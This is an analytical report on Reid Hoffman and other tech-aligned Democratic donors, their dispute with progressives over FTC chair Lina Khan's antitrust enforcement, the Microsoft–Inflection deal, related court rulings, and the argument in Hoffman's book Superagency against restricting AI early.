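# Reid Hoffman and tech-aligned Democratic donors on AI and antitrust

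## Who the donors are and what the Federal Trade Commission does

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and is one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, wants Democrats to encourage the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) and to stop what he regards as a war on big companies. Progressives, meaning the wing of the party and its allies that includes Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, want strict antitrust enforcement and less influence for wealthy donors. They suspect donors like Hoffman of protecting their own holdings. The two camps disagree about antitrust, AI regulation, and how much influence large donors should have.

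Hoffman is the best known of the tech-aligned Democratic donors, the technology founders and investors who fund Democrats and want the party to favour the growth of their industry. They do not all agree, and some of their old allies have left. Lichtenberg reported in *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats just said the party* (2025) that Hoffman complained on a podcast in July 2025 that Democrats "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" with attacks on cryptocurrency and on Big Tech. Hoffman stayed with the party, but by then Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had moved to the right, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling himself "politically homeless".

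### Hoffman's companies and investments

Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn in 2003, and Microsoft later bought it for $26.2 billion in cash. The sale did not in itself tie his fortune to Microsoft's share price, but he joined Microsoft's board in 2017, according to GeekWire (2026), and the company pays its directors partly in stock. He has long been an investor at Greylock Partners, a venture capital firm. Such firms buy stakes in young companies and make most of their money when one of those companies goes public or a larger company buys it.

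Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sat on its board until March 2023. He resigned, citing potential conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and with his own role at Inflection AI, a start-up he had founded in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and licensed the start-up's technology, reportedly for $650 million. In this kind of transaction, called a license-and-hire deal, the larger company gets the people and the technology without buying the start-up. Hoffman, as well as being a co-founder of Inflection, was a director of Microsoft at the time.

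Rana el Kaliouby, host of the podcast Pioneers of AI, described Hoffman as also an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, each of which had filed to go public, in the episode *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, recorded in June 2026. Hoffman argued that there was room for both to win "in an incredible way". An investor in both gains more from the growth of the whole sector than from one laboratory beating the other, which fits the policies Hoffman favours. He listed helping OpenAI and Microsoft to trust each other among the highlights of his time on Microsoft's board.

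Two of Hoffman's smaller holdings are relevant to his views on regulation. Manas AI, which he co-founded, uses AI to look for cancer drugs. Aurora, in which he invested, makes self-driving trucks. Aurora is based in California but chose Texas for its first test drives. According to Lichtenberg, Hoffman attributed the choice to Texas's "modern regulatory environment". Hoffman therefore argues partly from his experience as an investor, and it is hard for outsiders to separate that experience from his financial interest.

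Hoffman told Microsoft on June 2, 2026 that he would not stand for re-election to its board. Microsoft said in its filing that the decision did not result from any disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, and Hoffman said he wanted to go back to building a company, Manas. A conservative shareholder group, the National Legal and Policy Center, had opposed his re-election three years in a row, partly over his political activities, but shareholders re-elected him each time. In October, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that Hoffman would leave in December, according to the annual proxy statement. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page lists the shareholder meeting for December 8, 2026, so Hoffman was still a director in the first week of December. He told el Kaliouby that he would remain "a friend and an ally" to Microsoft's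 chief executive, Satya Nadella, and would keep helping after he left. He and Nadella had discussed strategy by telephone that day.

### Hoffman's giving, and Ron Conway

According to Lichtenberg, Hoffman gave tens of millions of dollars to Democratic candidates, state parties, advocacy groups and super PACs over the decade to 2025. His most noticed gift in 2024 was $7 million to Future Forward, the main super PAC backing Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. Egan's *LinkedIn billionaire is going all-in on Kamala Harris* reported the figure when Harris had been the presumptive nominee for three days, so Hoffman presumably gave most of the money while Biden was still the candidate. This timing weakens the case that he gave the money to Harris's supporters and then asked for something in return, but it does not settle whether a campaign hoping for more of his money would listen to him more closely.

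Ron Conway invests fairly small sums in very young companies through his San Francisco firm, SV Angel, and was an early backer of Google and PayPal. Such investors hold small stakes in many start-ups and depend on the few that go public or find a buyer. Conway has been influential in San Francisco politics since the early 2010s, when he backed Mayor Ed Lee and founded a civic group for the city's technology companies. In 2025 he backed Leading the Future, a super PAC network that the AI industry set up.

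### What the Federal Trade Commission does

Antitrust law forbids companies to build or keep monopolies by unfair means and lets the government block mergers that would harm competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) identifies three core federal antitrust statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws monopolization and unreasonable restraints of trade, such as price-fixing. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 created the FTC and bans "unfair methods of competition" and unfair or deceptive practices. The Clayton Act, also of 1914, prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". It also restricts interlocking directorates, in which one person makes business decisions for competing companies. Investors with seats on several boards have to keep this rule in mind.

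The FTC shares antitrust work with the Justice Department and also protects consumers. It does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court has held that any violation of the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act, so the agency can bring cases against the same conduct under the FTC Act. Being large, having a monopoly and charging high prices are all legal, though political arguments often blur this point. The FTC explains that a company breaks the law only if it gains or keeps its monopoly "through unreasonable methods".

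Mergers work differently, because the government can act before any harm has occurred. The FTC describes the review in these steps:

1. The companies notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, if the deal is large enough. Under Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), the minimum value rose to $133.9 million in February 2026. For most deals a 30-day waiting period then begins, during which the companies may not close.
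2. The two agencies agree which of them will review the deal.
3. The reviewing agency lets the period run out, ends it early, or sends a "second request" for documents and data. A second request stops the companies from closing until they have substantially complied with it and waited again, typically for another 30 days.
4. The agency then drops the matter, negotiates conditions that would restore competition, or asks a federal court for an injunction.

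The last step matters most for judging an FTC chair. Unless a court orders a halt, the companies may complete the deal once the waiting period ends. The FTC sued to stop Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the video game maker Activision Blizzard, for example, and failed. But companies sometimes abandon a deal when they learn the agency is likely to challenge it, and others may never propose one. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, claimed this effect as an achievement, telling Bloomberg that "we were able to achieve deterrence" in *FTC’s Khan Urges Agency to ‘Stay Aggressive’ After She Goes* (2025). Court wins and losses therefore show only part of a strict chair's effect, whether the deterred deals would have been good or bad.

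### How a president replaces the chair

The founding statute, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, provides for five commissioners. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The president picks the chair from among them. A 1950 reorganization plan gave the chair control of staff, the division of work and spending, subject to the commission's general policies. Suing a company still requires a vote of the commissioners, and the chair has one vote like the others.

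When a term expires, the commissioner stays on until a successor takes the seat. When Khan took office, the FTC (2021) gave the end of her term as September 25, 2024, about two months after Hoffman's interview and nearly four months before the next president's inauguration. Semafor's *Biden’s top trustbuster faces a battle to survive* (2024) noted that she could remain indefinitely until someone replaced her.

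"Replace" could therefore have meant either demoting Khan from chair or removing her from the commission. Harris could have named another sitting commissioner as chair on her first day in office, without a Senate vote. Khan would have lost control of the staff and the agenda but kept her seat and her vote. The law firm Kelley Drye noted in *What to Expect at the FTC Pre and Post-Inauguration* that she could stay on the commission even under a new acting chair. To remove her from the commission, Harris would have needed the Senate to confirm a successor. Harris could not realistically have fired her, because the law then allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not cover a disagreement over merger policy.

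Keeping Khan, as Sanders and Warren wanted, would have required no action from Harris at first. Securing Khan a new term would have been harder. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who voted for Khan in 2021, had since come to see her record as mixed, and Semafor took his remarks as a sign that she would struggle to match her earlier Republican support. Harris lost the election and never had to choose. Donald Trump took the quick route of elevating a sitting commissioner, making Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, chair on January 20, 2025.

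Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict a president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court, and that anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The dissenters objected that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

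In December 2026 the commission had two members, both Republicans. Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that Trump had nominated a third, Chris Mufarrige, and that the administration was hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats took control of Congress in January. The cap of three members from one party still applies, but it does not require a president to fill the other two seats, and the remaining commissioners can act despite vacancies. The next Democratic president will be able to remove every commissioner. Persuading the president, or the candidate, now matters more to both progressives and donors who care about antitrust than it did when Hoffman spoke up in 2024.

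### Super PACs and dark money

In the 2024 elections, federal law let a person give a candidate directly at most $3,300 for the primary and $3,300 for the general election, far less than $7 million. Gifts on Hoffman's scale go to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend independently on elections and a federal appeals court then struck down the limits on gifts to groups that only spend independently.

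The ban on coordination covers spending decisions, such as when and where an advertisement runs. It does not stop a donor from meeting the candidate or telling a television interviewer whom the candidate should appoint.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, the agency that oversees campaign finance. Dark money is political spending by groups that don't have to disclose their donors, mostly non-profit "social welfare" organizations and trade associations. Tax law lets these groups take part in politics as long as it is not their main purpose. They often give to super PACs, which then report the group as the donor without naming the people who funded it. Future Forward had an affiliated non-profit of this kind. Public totals for any large donor are therefore a minimum.

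### Which interests are on record

Hoffman's most direct interest at the time of the interview was in Microsoft, where he was a director, and Inflection, which he had co-founded. Egan reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into the deal between the two companies in June 2024. A month later, Hoffman said he hoped for a new FTC chair. His stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and his work at Greylock give him a broader interest in how government treats AI companies and the firms that might buy them. It is easier to establish that these stakes exist than how large they are. Conway's interest is also broad, because a firm with small holdings in many start-ups does better when there are many potential buyers and regulation is light.

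These facts are a good reason to discount claims that Hoffman or Conway ask others to take on trust, but they do not refute an argument whose premises anyone can check. Hoffman told CNN that Khan was acting "outside the scope" of her job. Even if he said so purely to protect Microsoft, he could have been right. Whether he was depends on the antitrust statutes and on how judges ruled in her cases.

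## The call to replace Lina Khan and the dispute over antitrust

Hoffman gave the CNN interview within days of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race on July 21, 2024. He said that Khan was "not helping America" and that he hoped Harris would replace her. "Antitrust is fine…Waging war is not," he said. He had few other complaints about the Democrats' economic policy. Egan reported that Hoffman called Harris more pro-business than Trump, whose tariffs he disliked. Egan also reported that Hoffman thought stability and the rule of law mattered far more to business than a change of two or three points in corporate tax.

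A day later, CNBC asked Barry Diller, chairman of the internet and media company IAC, whether he would lobby Harris to replace Khan. "Yeah, I would. I think she's a dope," he answered, according to Fox Business' *Two billionaire Harris donors want her to fire FTC Chair Lina Khan*. He soon retracted the insult, telling CNN that Khan was smart but "overreaches in disrupting sensible business combinations". Quartz noted that the FTC was then investigating several of IAC's subsidiaries.

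Sanders answered, "Billionaires should not be telling candidates who to be keeping on or not", and Warren said that Khan should of course continue her work. Khan had defenders well beyond the left. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, said they included several unions and Jacky Rosen, a centrist senator facing a hard re-election race in Nevada. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had praised Khan in February, which Hoffman said he found "entertaining".

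A Harris aide told CNN that there had been "no policy discussions" about replacing Khan. Harris's own view is hard to establish. *First Trump, now Harris* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) cites a New York Times report that Harris had privately criticized Khan's broad view of antitrust powers, but the report relied on one unnamed donor, who may have wanted the claim to be true.

By September, donors were applying pressure out of public view, repeatedly bringing up Khan on calls with Harris's staff and at fundraisers, according to *Billionaire donors want Kamala Harris to get rid of the regulators* (Mohsin, Gillespie and Basak, 2024). The article's sources thought it unlikely that anyone was withholding money over Khan. Many donors were annoyed with Hoffman and Diller, whose public remarks had made it harder for Harris to drop Khan without seeming beholden to billionaires.

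In October the investor Mark Cuban, who was campaigning for Harris, told Semafor that he would not keep Khan. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive congresswoman from New York, replied on X that if anyone went near Khan there would be "an out and out brawl" (Leeman, *AOC Promises ‘Out and Out Brawl’*).

### Hoffman as donor, expert and director

Critics objected to the size of Hoffman's gifts and also saw a conflict of interest in his ties to Microsoft and Inflection, whose deal Khan's agency was investigating. Jacobin's *Billionaire Donor Wants Kamala Harris to Fire the FTC Chair* made this charge in July, and Hoffman returned to CNN about a week after his first interview to answer it.

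Gizmodo's *Is LinkedIn Billionaire Reid Hoffman Trying to Bribe Kamala Harris* reproduced an exchange in which Hoffman told the anchor Jake Tapper, "I separate my roles as donor and [as] an expert." He said he supported Harris as a donor because she would be the best president, and that his view as an expert was that Khan's merger policy was bad for American business. He said he had "never tied the two ever, in any conversation". Tapper replied that the donor, the expert, the Microsoft director and the venture capitalist were "all the same guy".

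Hoffman then wrote on X that he had never spoken with Harris about Khan or the FTC, and would never presume to demand that she fire anyone. He pledged to support Harris whatever she decided. Dayen found an invitation to a call for business leaders the following Monday with Hoffman and two senior members of Harris's staff. A campaign spokesperson said it was not an official campaign event.

Hoffman answers the accusation that he was buying a decision reasonably well. Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain, and his support for Harris did not waver. His answer is much weaker on his seat on Microsoft's board. Directors owe loyalty to their company's shareholders, so even if he could set aside his role as a donor when speaking as an expert, he was giving his opinion on a regulator who was investigating a company he had a duty to look after. He could have said so before making his argument,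 but Dayen pointed out that his post on X did not mention the investigation.

### The donors' case against strict merger enforcement

Hoffman argued on X that Khan's "ongoing efforts to dismantle companies" weakened the innovation economy and affected how people like him "invest and create the next generation of entrepreneurial companies". He also argued that her efforts limited large technology companies' ability to compete abroad.

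The argument about start-ups is that venture capitalists depend on buyers, so blocking acquisitions discourages investment. Suppose an investor gives a young company a 10% chance of selling for $300 million, which makes the prospect worth $30 million on average. If regulators would block one in three such sales, that value falls to $20 million, and an investor who needs $25 million to justify the risk puts the money elsewhere. The start-up never exists, so nobody can later identify it as a loss caused by antitrust policy. Delay can do similar damage even when the regulator approves a deal, because a young company may run out of cash during a long review.

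Cuban made the argument about scale most bluntly. He wrote on X that AI was "a zero sum race for global dominance" and that losing it would have more than economic consequences. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that trying to break up the biggest technology companies put American leadership in AI at risk. The argument has some force because advanced AI requires a lot of capital, which the largest companies have. Cuban added that several companies were already fighting to win and that their competition was "moving everyone forward". He was therefore objecting to government intervention in a market he considered competitive, which is more defensible than arguing for monopoly.

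### Khan's case for competition

Khan doubts that large companies are good owners for small ones. In September 2024 she told The New York Times that the promised efficiencies of mergers often fail to appear, and that companies without enough competition do not pass them on to customers (Ma, 2024, *FTC Chair Lina Khan sees parallels in Kamala Harris’s record*).

Two weeks after losing the FTC chair, Khan applied her antitrust argument to AI in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that rivalled American ones at apparently far lower cost. American technology companies had long said that the best AI required enormous investment and that government should shield them from competition to keep the country ahead. Khan wrote that DeepSeek undermined both claims. She called it "the canary in the coal mine", a warning that an industry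 with too little competition at home becomes vulnerable to rivals abroad.

Much of Khan's evidence is historical. She argues that antitrust action against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft between the 1970s and the 1990s helped create the openings that allowed Silicon Valley to grow. She cites Boeing as an example of the opposite policy, because Washington treated it as a national champion and let it absorb its last domestic rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Khan holds that the merger damaged Boeing's engineering culture and contributed to its later safety problems. In AI, she points to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, but the company made little use of it until some of them left to join or found other firms.

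That last example is weaker than it looks. The breakthrough came from a dominant company that could fund open-ended research. Start-ups turned it into products faster, but OpenAI then relied on billions of dollars from Microsoft. The history of AI so far fits a division of labour between large and small companies about as well as it fits Khan's claim that disruptive outsiders produce the breakthroughs.

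Commentators read DeepSeek in opposite ways. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a piece supporting Khan, which pointed out that DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic were all start-ups. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, ran a piece arguing that DeepSeek had refuted the claim by Khan and her allies that newcomers could not match the giants' data and computing power. This is a problem for Khan, because if a small company can challenge the giants "on the cheap", as she wrote, their hold on AI models cannot be very strong.

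Khan's better argument concerns the businesses above and below the models. In *Lina Khan on AI and More*, an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), she described AI as a stack of markets for chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can favour its own products in the next. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computing power that AI developers depend on, so they may have little incentive to make models that need less of it. People also reach AI largely through browsers, phones and search engines that a few companies own. DeepSeek showed that an outsider could build a good model, but not that one could get equal treatment from a cloud provider or become the default on a phone.

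Three days before Khan lost the chair, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on part of this problem, covering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, with Anthropic. Staff described contracts that required the AI developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could make it harder for a developer to change provider, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor's technology. Staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law or measure whether prices or quality had suffered, so the report shows that Khan's mechanism is plausible but not how large its effect is.

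### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, which it designed to be a friendly, emotionally intelligent companion. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) put the start-up's fundraising at about $1.3 billion, at a valuation of $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft took over most of what made the company valuable. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later went through the agreements one by one. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft:

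- hired almost the whole team, including Suleyman and a second co-founder, Karén Simonyan;
- paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property;
- paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring;
- enlarged a line of credit that it already provided to Inflection;
- agreed to lend Inflection engineers from the departed team for a transition period.

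The CMA blacked out the sums in its published decision. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million, and says that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Those investors included Hoffman's firm, Greylock.

A purchase of this size would have required notice to the FTC, since the reporting threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million. But job offers are not a purchase, and US merger rules generally treat a licence as an acquisition of assets only if it is exclusive, so Microsoft filed nothing. The FTC's June 2024 inquiry examined whether the company had designed the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding review. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Not-Acquisition of Inflection Draws Antitrust Concerns* (2024) reported that the agency had subpoenaed documents going back two years. Ted Shelton,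 an Inflection executive, answered that Microsoft had "no investment in our company". Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not need another one or its brand.

The CMA decided on September 4, 2024 that the deal was a merger in substance. It reasoned that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, especially in a field where technology becomes outdated without the people who develop it, and that Microsoft had also acquired the licence. It still cleared the deal, because Pi had a very small share of British chatbot traffic and had failed to build its audience. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a threat, and potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's model found nothing that made it more attractive than established rivals. In assessing competition, the CMA counted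 ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, which made the deal harder to clear.

Progressives were right that Microsoft had bought the working part of a company without calling it a purchase. They had a weaker case on the deal's effects, because Microsoft had not removed a strong competitor. The British clearance does not settle the American inquiry, because a company can break the law by failing to notify regulators of a merger even if the merger is harmless. The FTC has not announced an outcome.

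Other large companies have since made similar deals, among them Amazon with Adept, Google with Character AI and Nvidia with the chip designer Groq. In January 2026 Ferguson, Khan's successor as chair, said the FTC was beginning to examine whether such deals were attempts to get around merger review. He blamed Biden-era policy for the deals, according to LexisNexis, which noted that regulators had not yet unwound any. The same month another Republican commissioner, Mark Meador, warned companies against "creative deal structures", according to Bloomberg Government's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In February Warren and other senators pressed the FTC and the Justice Department to review three of the deals, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* that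 the FTC's top antitrust official said in March that the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements.

Ferguson's complaint about his predecessors helps the donors' case a little, since companies would have less reason to use convoluted deal structures if ordinary acquisitions were easier. But the Inflection deal also weakens the donors' central claim, because the investors got their money even when Khan was at her most active. For a start-up whose value lies mainly in its staff, strict enforcement seems to have changed how investors exit without preventing them from doing so.

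### How judges ruled

Hoffman's complaint that Khan was acting "outside the scope" of her job fails for most of her merger cases. Challenging mergers under the Clayton Act is part of that job, and an agency that loses such a challenge has misjudged the case but hasn't exceeded its powers. In August 2024, however, Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, found that the FTC had exceeded its powers by banning noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival, and struck down the ban. Hoffman had praised Khan's work on noncompetes earlier that month.

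In the Activision case, the FTC argued that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox, would have reason to withhold Call of Duty games from rival consoles and streaming services. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to block the purchase in July 2023, citing Microsoft's contracts to keep supplying rivals. An appeals court upheld her decision in May 2025, and the FTC dropped the case. Khan's record in court improved after early defeats like this one. In December 2024, for example, a judge blocked the $25 billion merger of the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons.

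The cases that bear most directly on AI began before Khan took office. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Khan's FTC rewrote the complaint after a judge threw out the first version. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He said the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the ruling and had failed to do so, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. Donors can fairly cite the case as an example of a market changing faster than the government's theory of it. But Boasberg did not decide that the purchases were harmless when Meta made them more than a decade earlier. If courts take this long, regulators have a stronger reason to stop a doubtful merger at the start.

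The Justice Department did better against Google. Judge Amit Mehta held in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Khan describes the same kind of exclusion of rivals. In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Mehta thus shared some of the donors' optimism about AI, even though he accepted the government's account of Google's past conduct, and he chose a remedy meant to keep Google from using its search monopoly to win the AI market.

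### Mergers and the funding of start-ups

Both sides make predictions about investment that researchers can test, though nobody has tested them cleanly. In *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (2017), Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found that venture investment rose after countries passed laws that made takeovers easier and fell after American states passed laws that made them harder. These results support the claim that investors care about finding buyers. But takeover laws affect companies of every size, whereas Khan's critics are mostly defending purchases by a few very large companies.

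*Kill Zone* (2020), by Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, found that in the three years after Google or Facebook made a large purchase, venture investment in start-ups similar to the acquired company fell by more than 40%. On this account, investors avoid companies that would have to compete with a giant's newly acquired product. The study covered only a handful of purchases, and large companies may tend to buy when a field is near its peak, in which case investment would have fallen anyway. The two studies are compatible, because a sale can reward the investors in one company and deter potential investors in its competitors.

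Both sides cite single cases, which are weak evidence. Drop Site News' *Kamala Faces Her First Political Test* cited the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia tried to buy. The FTC sued, the companies abandoned the deal, and Arm went public at a high price while Nvidia's value soared. But Arm was a mature business with customers across the industry, and demand for AI chips explains Nvidia's rise. M.G. Siegler, in *Earth to Lina Khan*, mocked the FTC's opposition to Amazon's purchase of "a robot vacuum company", iRobot. Amazon abandoned that deal in January 2024, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and was taken over by its Chinese manufacturer. This is about as bad an outcome as the donors could have predicted, but European regulators had also opposed the sale, so Khan's FTC deserves only part of the blame.

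Dealmakers complained about the slump in deals during Khan's tenure, but it is also hard to attribute to her. Interest rates rose from near zero to more than 5% in 2022 and 2023, which would have depressed takeovers and venture funding under any chair.

### Antitrust after Khan

Khan's departure reversed less of her policy than the donors might have expected. Ferguson kept the merger guidelines that her FTC and the Justice Department had issued in 2023, and the FTC took the Meta case to trial and appealed when it lost. However, the agency became more willing to settle merger cases by negotiating conditions. Khan worries about favouritism under the new administration, and told Krugman there was a "very serious risk" that companies with access to the White House would get rules written to suit them. An investor who disliked her policy might share that worry, since a small start-up is unlikely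 to have such access.

Researchers can now compare investment before and after January 2025, which they could not do when Hoffman spoke. If fear of the FTC had been holding back investment, funding should have recovered more in fields where the likely buyers were the companies Khan pursued than in fields where she had little influence. Total AI funding cannot settle this, because enthusiasm for the technology would have raised it anyway. A better test would follow start-ups whose sales regulators narrowly blocked or narrowly allowed, and count the new companies that investors funded in the same fields. Testing Khan's theory about the layers of AI would require knowing what cloud companies charge the AI developers they own shares in, what they charge other developers, and who gets computing power first when it is scarce. That evidence is mostly in private contracts.

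## Superagency and Hoffman's case against restricting AI early

One of the donors' complaints about strict merger policy is that nobody can see the companies that are never founded because of it. Hoffman makes a similar complaint about early AI regulation in *Superagency*, written with the technology journalist Greg Beato. Hoffman and Beato (2025) argue that restricting a technology before people have used it deprives society of its benefits, and that wide use is the best way to find its faults.

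### Human agency as the test of a technology

In "What Could Possibly Go Right?", the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato define human agency as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". They judge a technology by whether it adds to that ability. Critics expected the printing press to spread heresy and the car to destroy family life, and labour experts in 1961 expected automation to leave many people permanently unemployed. Hoffman and Beato respond that American unemployment is now lower than it was in 1961.

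The "super" in *Superagency* refers to benefits that reach people through other people's use of a technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), Hoffman gave the example of a car, which lets its owner travel further but also lets a doctor visit a sick child who cannot travel. He expects AI to work the same way, and imagines a medical assistant on every smartphone that is better than today's average family doctor and costs less than $5 an hour to run.

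Hoffman's claim is that society as a whole gains in the long run, not that everyone gains at once. He told Fast Company Middle East that the car was "broadly additive" but changed the agency of people who drove carriages, and he told the Council that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press. The unemployment rate shows that automation did not cause permanent mass joblessness, but it is a poor measure of what happened to the bakers and meatcutters who lost their trades. The list of examples is also selective. Asbestos and leaded petrol spread widely too, and societies eventually decided they would have been better off without them.

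### The four camps

Hoffman sorts people into four camps by their attitude to AI, which Knowledge at Wharton summarizes roughly as follows:

- Doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it.
- Gloomers think AI is inevitable and will take people's jobs.
- Zoomers want to go ahead at full speed.
- Bloomers want to go ahead but are willing to brake.

Hoffman calls himself a bloomer. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he said that the first versions of a technology are often not very good and that people have to shape it, whereas zoomers assume any new technology will turn out well.

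The scheme makes Hoffman's position look like the sensible middle and has no obvious place for his progressive critics. It ranks people by how hopeful they are about AI, while Khan and Warren mostly worry about who will control it. Someone can be as hopeful as Hoffman about AI in medicine and still want to stop three cloud companies from controlling the technology.

### Iterative deployment and permissionless innovation

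Hoffman and Beato take the term "iterative deployment" from OpenAI. It means that a company releases a version of its product, watches how people use it, corrects the faults and releases another. *Superagency* argues that experts and regulators cannot design the future in advance, so it makes more sense to learn from use and change course when the evidence changes.

They also argue that prohibition would fail because companies and countries compete, and the more powerful a technology is, the harder it is to get all of them to hold back. In *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, Hoffman told Goldman (2025) that he had never seen humanity collectively decide how much disruption to accept. He said companies have a right to offer products, people have a right to adopt them, and "broadly, the market can choose". He allowed that cigarettes and opioids were harder cases.

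That exception is an important concession that free choice is a poor guide when a product is addictive or its harm appears late. The broader claim that humans will create any technology they can is also too strong, since governments have discouraged human cloning fairly successfully for decades. But Hoffman's doubts about a ban on AI are still reasonable, because AI offers countries far more military and commercial advantage than cloning does.

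Permissionless innovation is the rule that a company may launch a product without prior official approval. It differs from iterative deployment, which describes how a careful company behaves, because it determines who decides whether the company has been careful enough. A company could release its models in stages under a licensing system, and without one a careless rival could skip the stages. Prior approval has prevented harm in medicine. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, and spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere.

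Hoffman and Beato title one chapter "Innovation is Safety". Jorge Arango (2025), in a favourable review titled *Superagency*, explains their view that innovation and safety reinforce each other because developers make a technology safer by improving it. Hoffman and Beato suggest public testing as a first step before new laws. Public tests let everyone compare models on the same measure, give companies with poor scores a reason to improve, and are quicker to revise than statutes. They work less well when developers train their models to pass them or when testers did not anticipate the harm, and a bad score does not oblige anyone to withdraw a product.

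### What the history of the car shows

Cars are the most useful example in *Superagency* because their record is long enough to check. In KQED's *In "SuperAgency," Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us*, Hoffman and his co-author compare the physical mobility that cars gave people with the new mental powers they expect from AI. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that iterative deployment had "worked for cars" and that it "didn't mean no regulation". Industry resisted seat belts, and government was right to insist on them. He infers that AI rules should likewise respond to what happens, not to everything that might happen.

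The early figures support Hoffman. Deaths on American roads fell from about 18 per 100 million miles driven in 1925 to about 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed the first major federal law on vehicle safety. Manufacturers do not deserve all the credit, since roads improved and states introduced licences and traffic rules. But Americans drove so much more that annual deaths rose from a little over 20,000 to about 51,000. In the early 1960s even the death rate per mile was rising, while carmakers' profits grew.

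By then engineers knew of remedies that most cars lacked. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) points out that engineers first showed in the 1950s that airbags could work, but the United States did not require them in all new passenger cars until 1998. The government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Carmakers called each requirement premature and said customers would choose safety features if they wanted them.

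The rules' effect on deaths is harder to establish than either side suggests. The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* says that deaths had fallen considerably by 1980, after Nader's book on dangerous car design led to federal regulation, and that the rules forced carmakers to innovate. But about 51,000 people died in 1980, as in 1966, though the death rate per mile had fallen by roughly two-fifths. Science Serving Society, which publishes work on traffic safety, finds no visible drop in the American death rate in response to the 1966 law. The one sharp dip came in 1974, when an oil embargo and lower speed limits made people drive more slowly.

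This is good evidence against a sudden effect, but nobody should have expected one. Old cars stay on the road for years, and a belt doesn't protect a driver who leaves it unfastened. American states only began requiring drivers to wear belts in the 1980s, while the Australian state of Victoria did so in 1970. The dip in 1974 was also partly due to a legal speed limit, so it hardly shows that regulation was useless.

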